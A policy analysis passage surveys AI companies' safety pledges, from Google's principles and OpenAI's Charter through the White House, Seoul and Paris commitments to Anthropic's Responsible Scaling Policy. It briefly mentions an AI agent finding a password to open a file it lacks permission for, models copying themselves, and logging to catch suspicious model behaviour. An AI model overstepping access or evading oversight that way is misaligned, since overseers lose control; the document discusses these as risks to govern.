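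DeepMind had made earlier promises of its own. Hassabis has said that the terms of its sale to Google in 2014 barred any military or intelligence use of its technology, and in 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Although a condition of sale sounds much stronger than principles published on a web page, the people best placed to insist on it were probably DeepMind's founders, who had become Google employees. One of them, Hassabis, co-wrote the 2025 post.

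### The Partnership on AI and OpenAI's Charter

Google had signed up to shared principles before Maven. In September 2016 it founded the Partnership on AI with DeepMind, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The partnership's eight tenets commit members to open research and dialogue, to AI that is reliable and works within secure constraints, and to opposing uses that would violate international conventions or human rights. None of the tenets rules out a product, and they address long-term risk only through general language about safety. Competing companies could all agree to them because none had to change its plans.

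OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

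The promise in OpenAI's Charter is a rare attempt by a single company to solve the collective action problem of racing. If rivals believed it, the leader could slow down for testing, because at least one competitor would not rush past. Before acting on the promise, OpenAI would have to conclude that the rival shared the right values, was careful enough, was close to AGI and was ahead. The Charter leaves these judgements to OpenAI, which would have strong commercial reasons to find at least one condition unmet. The rival would also have to accept terms, because the details would be set in "case-by-case agreements".

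The promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure as a more conventional business, lists it among the commitments that survived the restructuring of October 2025. But OpenAI now presents other principles as its guide. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive set out five (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not mention the Charter or the promise, but wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In June OpenAI (2026) named the same five principles as the basis of its work and its public policy.

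Collaborating until a problem is solved is different from giving up the race to someone else, and OpenAI has since moved further toward collaboration. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Shared limits would be fairer to OpenAI than a promise that binds it alone, and perhaps more realistic, but they depend on rivals agreeing. The old promise to give up the race needed only OpenAI and one rival. It is still formally in effect, but nobody has publicly invoked it, and it would be unwise to rely on it.

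### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

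Google's principles covered which products the company would build, and OpenAI's promise covered how it would compete. Microsoft's draft mostly covers how a model should behave. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, under the draft, an agent that is updating a company's database and lacks permission to open a file should stop and report the problem, even if it could find a password that would let it finish.

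Such rules bear directly on loss of control, and a tester with access to the model can check whether it follows them by setting up the locked file and watching what it does. It is unclear whether models will obey them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, noted that the company was still asking for comments. The code covers only Microsoft's in-house models, according to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. But Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, and Fortune (2026) reported that it owned 27% of OpenAI's stock.

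Rules for a model also do not settle when the company itself should stop. Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". A month later, in the Bloomberg interview *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), he pledged to halt work on any system with "the potential to run away from us". He did not say what evidence would show such potential or who would decide.

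### Who could hold a company to its code

Staff have the best record. At Google they helped to end a contract in 2018 and produced a text that the company followed for several years. Their failure in 2026 suggests that their power depends on circumstances, since fewer people signed and the government had just shown with Anthropic what could happen to a company that refused. Turner had focused on a few people who would be hard to replace, above all Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in court, but Google signed anyway. Turner concludes that society cannot rely on principled individuals and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

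Customers are a limited check on corporate AI codes. The Pentagon, the customer in this case, wanted fewer restrictions. Ordinary Gemini users could leave in protest, but they cannot see what the model does on a classified network.

Boards can replace executives, and some have a formal role in AI policy. At Microsoft, a board committee oversees the company's responsible AI programmes. But a board that answers to shareholders has little reason to defend a principle that loses the company contracts, and it can approve a weaker version as easily as a stronger one. Google has revised its AI Principles, and Anthropic has changed its safety policy.

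Courts can do little once a company has openly withdrawn a promise. OpenAI is a partial exception because it began as a charity. Its non-profit foundation controls the business, and when OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could attach conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use its charitable assets for their intended purpose.

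Here an official with legal powers can hold an AI company to part of its stated mission, but critics doubt that the arrangement works as intended. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment from October 2026. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and had removed every reference to safety by the latest one, though it still uses such language elsewhere. To enforce the promise to assist a rival, an attorney general would first have to prove that the rival was careful, well-intentioned and close to AGI.

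## Company pledges to governments: the White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

Google addressed its 2018 principles to the public and could rewrite them without asking anyone. From 2023, AI companies also made pledges to governments. These pledges are voluntary, but a president who announces one has some reason to care whether the companies keep it. The two best-known sets are the eight commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

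### The eight White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the three-page text.

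The first two commitments concern product safety. Companies promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm, with independent experts as well as their own staff. Testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, bias, and a model's capacity to control physical systems or copy itself. Companies also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments.

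The next two pledges concern security. Companies would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Companies would also reward outsiders who report flaws.

The last four commitments are meant to earn public trust. Companies would:

- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and pictures;
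- report what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
- do research on risks to society;
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand and benefit from AI.

The tests for self-copying and control of physical systems are the most closely related to long-term risk. But the companies promised only to run these tests, so a company that found its model could copy itself to another server would have kept its promise whatever it did next.

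The signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect, so both sides presented them as a stopgap.

### Which models the promises covered

The July 2023 pledges applied to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and several other models as examples of that frontier, so the pledges did not cover any model that people could use on the day of signing.

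The wording suited companies at the front of the field but made little sense for the September group, several of which were well behind. So the White House changed it in September to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. If a company's best model was far weaker than GPT-4 and it was about to release a somewhat better one, the September wording would require it to red-team the new model and report on it, while the July wording would require nothing for that model.

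Both versions left out models already on sale, and new models that were smaller or cheaper than a company's best. The July text also didn't specify whether "current" meant July 2023 or the time of each model's release. If it meant July 2023, the promises would eventually cover almost every serious model; otherwise, they would cover only models more powerful than any before them. The watermarking promise applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, so a company that was slow to develop one could release unmarked pictures in the meantime.

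### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their word by splitting the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements. A company received a point if it had itself published enough evidence by December 31, 2024, and no point otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship.

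Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The whole team discussed the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguity in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway, but none had a programme that met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology.

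Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the listed risks. Amazon had published no evidence of testing for self-replication, and Microsoft's testing tools did not cover it. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models.

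Apple's score shows how the method works. It met four indicators out of 30.

| Commitment | Apple's points | Average, all 16 companies | What Apple had published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 35% | An account of its red-teaming, without the risks covered |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | 53% | Membership of the AI Safety Institute's consortium |
| Securing model weights | 0 of 3 | 17% or 23% | Nothing specific to weights |
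| Outside reports of flaws | 0 of 2 | 34% | A reward scheme that left out AI systems |
| Marking AI content | 0 of 4 | 92% | An intention to label generated images |
| Public reporting | 1 of 7 | 64% | Its models' capabilities |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 55% | Research on AI safety and on privacy |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 35% | AI teaching for developers, not workers or the public |

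Apple narrowly missed several of these points. For instance, it had red-teamed its models, but its technical report did not list the areas it had tested. It also had less time than the others because it signed only five months before the cut-off.

Marking AI content accounts for much of the gap between Apple and the mid-ranked companies. Companies whose flagship models produce no sound or pictures had nothing to mark and automatically received all four points, which equal Apple's entire score. Without those points, Nvidia would fall from 50% to 42% and Anthropic from 80% to 77%. This rule only partly explains the high average for marking content, because the eight companies that do generate sound or pictures still averaged about 84%, better than on any other commitment.

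The companies scored worst on securing model weights, whose theft cannot be undone. The paper gives their average score as 17% in one place, with 11 companies at zero, and as 23% in another. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which is counted among the 11 zeros but has full marks in the detailed scores. Either way, most signatories had published nothing to show that they protected their weights.

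### What the scores can and cannot bear

The study's main weakness is that it treats non-disclosure as failure, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well, tell no one and score zero. It would have good reason to keep quiet, because a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure must be possible without revealing too much.

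The scoring could also be generous, as the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scoring was also sometimes inconsistent. Google earned the point for reporting limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI described several safety problems with its o1 model but did not get the point because the description was not comprehensive. Gaps of one or two points, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore mean little. The gap between 25 points and 4 is significant, as is the near-absence of evidence on model weights.

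An earlier check using a different method had similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and reporting. Neither check could show how much of this the companies would have done without a pledge.

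Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. First, commitments should be precise, giving a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. A pledge to "protect children" gives neither. Second, commitments should fit the company. Asking a firm that hardly develops models to guard model weights makes little sense, and a later set of White House commitments, on sexual images made without consent, gave different companies different duties. Third, the public should be able to verify the commitments, for example through a report from each company six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its promises to its actions, which critics could check.

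### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month they signed the White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Membership itself earned points, because the forum passes information about risks among its members and belonging to it could satisfy two of the 30 indicators. These points explain at most a fifth of the gap. The forum has also published technical reports meant to help companies keep their voluntary commitments, and these may have had some effect.

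The July signatories also scored higher, averaging 69% compared with 45% for the September group. This is nearly the same finding as the one for the forum's members, who are the July signatories except Inflection, which scored only 37%. The most likely explanation is that the commitments described what the largest developers were already doing or planning. An industry association like the forum can spread good practice, but its members are the companies whose conduct is in question.

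### From the G7 to Seoul

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, also issued an international code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Many of its 11 points are also in the White House text, including those on risk management, transparency reports and the security of model weights, but it adds data protection and technical standards. Companies signed the White House commitments but not the G7 code. Under the code, developers should not build systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but each developer decides what counts as substantial.

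The Seoul commitments were meant to fill that gap. Sixteen companies agreed to them, nine of which had also signed at the White House. The other seven included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Elon Musk's xAI and Zhipu from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. The preamble repeats all eight White House promises, and the text adds a new requirement that each company publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

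A framework had to include thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The company had to explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It should also be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

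Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to give a biology student serious help in making a dangerous virus. Its testers find that a new model can do this, so the company adds filters and tests again. It may release the model if the filters work, but it has promised not to if the testers keep getting around them, regardless of how much it has spent on training or what its rivals are doing.

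None of the eight White House commitments had such a consequence. A rule of this kind also deals directly with long-term risk, provided that the company's thresholds include loss of control, which the text does not require. It has several soft spots:

- The company sets its own thresholds. It should seek input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the result.
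- Companies need to assess risks during training only "as appropriate". A company that tests only finished models can discover that it has already built the thing it promised not to develop.
- Companies may change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons.
- They must explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks, "if at all". A company could comply by stating that no outsider does.

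The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind can argue that its models are no longer covered.

### The deadline and the disputes that followed

Most of the 16 companies had published a framework when the Paris summit opened in February 2025. xAI released only a draft that month, missed its own May date for a final version and published one in August. The governments also gave the deadline little attention. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that companies presented their frameworks away from the summit, at hastily organised events in hotels around Paris. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

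It is easier to check whether a company has published a document than whether it has behaved as it promised. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments. The text does not clearly support either side, since it calls for "public transparency" but sets no date for it relative to a model's release. It also names nobody to decide such cases.

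As of 2026, no independent body judges whether companies have kept the commitments. The summits that might have created one moved on to other subjects. After the summit in India, the French safety organisation CeSIA criticised the final text as weak. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues that companies will eventually abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It proposes a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify agreed red lines. It is unclear whether inspectors could check AI development as they check nuclear material, but the Seoul commitments depend on companies reporting their own breaches.

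### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork.

Canada's government listed six countries as signatories that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also names four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. It describes the call as still open to new signatures. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana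 AI.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all American, so the government best placed to hold them to the text has not signed it. Only five of the 16 companies that made pledges in Seoul signed in Paris. The other 11 include Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu.

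The Paris Call addresses long-term risk more directly than either earlier text. It lists loss of control and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) among the risks that a common testing framework should address. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and while only their own staff use it. The White House promise to red-team public releases had largely missed these stages. The signatories also plan to warn one another of serious incidents, and governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

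But the call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports CeSIA's complaint that it lacks means of enforcement. Much of its wording commits the signatories to very little. Developers "acknowledge" the danger that someone will remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing news of incidents. Companies do promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This could become a real duty in countries that have such standards, but it adds nothing yet in countries that don't.

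### Did the pledges become more precise?

The pledges became more precise from 2023 to 2024. The White House text did not specify how much red-teaming was enough, whereas the Seoul text required companies to publish a framework by a particular date, with thresholds and a consequence for crossing them. Some of this precision depended on the companies, whose frameworks were to supply the decisive numbers and definitions. Wang and colleagues had asked for a specific goal and for evidence that would show whether a company had reached it. The Seoul text provided both for publishing a framework, but not for following one.

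The Paris Call did not continue the trend. It covers more subjects, and its promise of a shutdown mechanism is fairly concrete, but for most of its promises, an outsider would struggle to show that a signatory had broken them. It also does not ask companies to report on how they kept their earlier promises.

The pledges loosened most clearly on outside testing. In 2023 companies promised red-teaming that drew on independent experts for all major public releases the text covered. In 2024 they agreed that risk assessments should consider the results of independent evaluators "as appropriate". In 2026 developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with their existing arrangements. The later texts cover more than the first's narrow set of models, but each leaves a company more room to decide that a particular model needs no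 outside test.

Part of the reason may be who had to agree to each text. Two months before the Paris Call, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). No company had to agree to that text. The Paris Call cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among its foundations, but the companies that signed the Paris Call accepted testing only where appropriate.

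## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and other company safety frameworks

Companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit already had a model to follow. Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), eight months earlier, in September 2023. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly, so the policy's history is the longest record of what a company does with its own rules as its models approach the limits in them.

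### The if-then design of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made conditional promises. As Anthropic (2026) later described it, if a model passed a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL, with higher numbers for stricter sets.

A model that could seriously help a science graduate make a biological weapon, for instance, needed ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause development and release until they were. The threat of a pause gave everyone in the company, including staff who cared mainly about the next launch, a reason to finish the safeguards on time.

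Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy and that governments would take notice when a model crossed one of its thresholds. It expected that no single company could provide the safeguards needed for the most capable models, and was counting on governments to help by the time those models arrived. It left AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) and the levels above it largely undefined.

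Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had some of its intended effects. To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed more accurate filters for content about chemical and biological weapons, and it put the full standard into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and several legislatures have since required frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

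But Anthropic also changed the rules as it went. Anthropic (2026) gives a history of the versions and includes some of the company's lapses. In 2024 it completed one round of tests three days late and, in other tests, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six. These were small matters, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic disclosed them. A more significant change came in May 2025, when Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 that same month.

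It also proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

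A threshold for AI research caused similar trouble. It applied to any model that could do all the work of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher, and crossing it would have required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and removed the threshold.

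Williams and Freund point to a flaw in the old design that may help explain this. Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the people responsible for declaring it had a reason not to.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, divides the company's earlier promises into two sets: what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second set "unilaterally".

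The difference is clearest for automated research, where AI systems do the work of a large team of top scientists. Anthropic itself plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- find more ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

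Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that nobody could cause a catastrophe with their models, including a company's own chief executive or a hostile state that tried to steal a model. That would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, a security standard that Anthropic had earlier presented as its own future obligation.

Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, and the change concerns what it will do when more capable models arrive. Williams and Freund note that the new text also drops radiological and nuclear risks and any mention of cyber operations, without explanation.

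Two new kinds of document are meant to compensate. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as goals it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. It has met several, including one set in February that required its internal system for finding ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic chose this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

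The second is a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all public models, plus any models used only by Anthropic's staff that pose significant extra risk. The company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If it thinks AI is imposing a high risk industry-wide, it has to say so even when it goes ahead.

The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve each report and make the resulting decisions on development and release. They need the consent of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to protect the company's public mission, only if their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public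 version could not judge it. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures.

### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, in April, the company stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

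Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two alternative conditions for reaching the threshold for automated research. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress.

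Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply from year to year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling the work each researcher gets done would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

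In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then read the private version of the Risk Report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). "Less than two" was correct, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

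Five days after that review, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged in its newest model's documentation that the model did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both can be true, and found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website. Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check this forecast, because Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

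The outside reviews were a real advance on earlier practice, but they had limits, which the reviewers described. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an early and fairly light review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence behind them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a fair safety concern, but a company guarding trade secrets would give the same reason.

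Under the older versions, crossing a threshold like this one required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready or stop. Under version 3.4, it has to carry out its plans for logging, security and testing, and report on them. It has gone somewhat further than that. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

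Fourteen days is well short of the 60 to 90 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. After the announcement, his *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) put the proposed new speed at 85 km/h. Amodei replies that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The six-week delay is the more substantial step, since it set back a leading company's work on its next model and no rule required it.

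### The argument about rivals

Anthropic justified version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to finish its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

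A simple game between two companies, A and B, shows the structure. Each has a powerful model whose safeguards are not ready, and each can wait or release. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

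If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. So A does better by releasing no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

A promise to pause changes the payoffs if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose A has publicly promised to pause, and releasing anyway would lose it 2 points in customers, staff and reputation. Releasing now brings A 2 points if B waits and −1 if B releases, so A waits in both cases. But B has promised nothing and still releases its unsafe model, which leaves A with 0, the worst result in the original table. Both companies would wait if both faced the penalty, which a law can ensure but a promise by one company cannot.

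Version 3.0 partly attempts this with conditional promises in an appendix. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it does. In the table, A offers to wait if B waits. The weak point is that the condition covers every such competitor, so one careless company releases Anthropic from the duty.

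If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly no one else will soon, it also promises to delay as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The research threshold has now been met, so whether this promise applies may depend only on how close Anthropic judges its competitors to be. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a rival has introduced at a similar or lower cost, though not necessarily to delay anything in the meantime.

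The table covers only what is good for the companies. Anthropic claims that a pause by one careful developer could also leave everyone else less safe, which is harder to establish. A lone pause removes the danger from that company's own models and may ease the pressure on its rivals, who no longer have to outrun it. But it also means losing safety research and influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes that influence as a "Race to the Top", in which employees and customers who prefer a careful company push others to match it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He also concedes that the strategy works better for the leader, and that being ahead speeds up the field.

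Nobody has measured these effects against each other. A company has a stronger case for continuing when it has many capable rivals, because stopping would change little, but its good example probably has less effect too.

### Was it a broken promise?

Critics who felt misled can cite Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Most readers would take that as a promise to stop if necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. Others think "implied" understates how firm the commitment was.

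Anthropic's defenders can point to an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, and said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put real effort into urging the US government to act.

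So the commitment had been conditional since October 2024, but only in a footnote, while the document's first sentence still sounded absolute. The footnote is a poor defence against the charge of misleading people because, as Williams and Freund write, Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and did not correct it. But it does show that Anthropic retreated in two steps, and that the step that loosened the text more may have attracted less notice. Before Version 3.0, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now begins with more modest ones and will tighten them if rivals are strict or far behind.

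Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to view it more positively. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They saw three options for the company: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own extra risk was small even when it was not.

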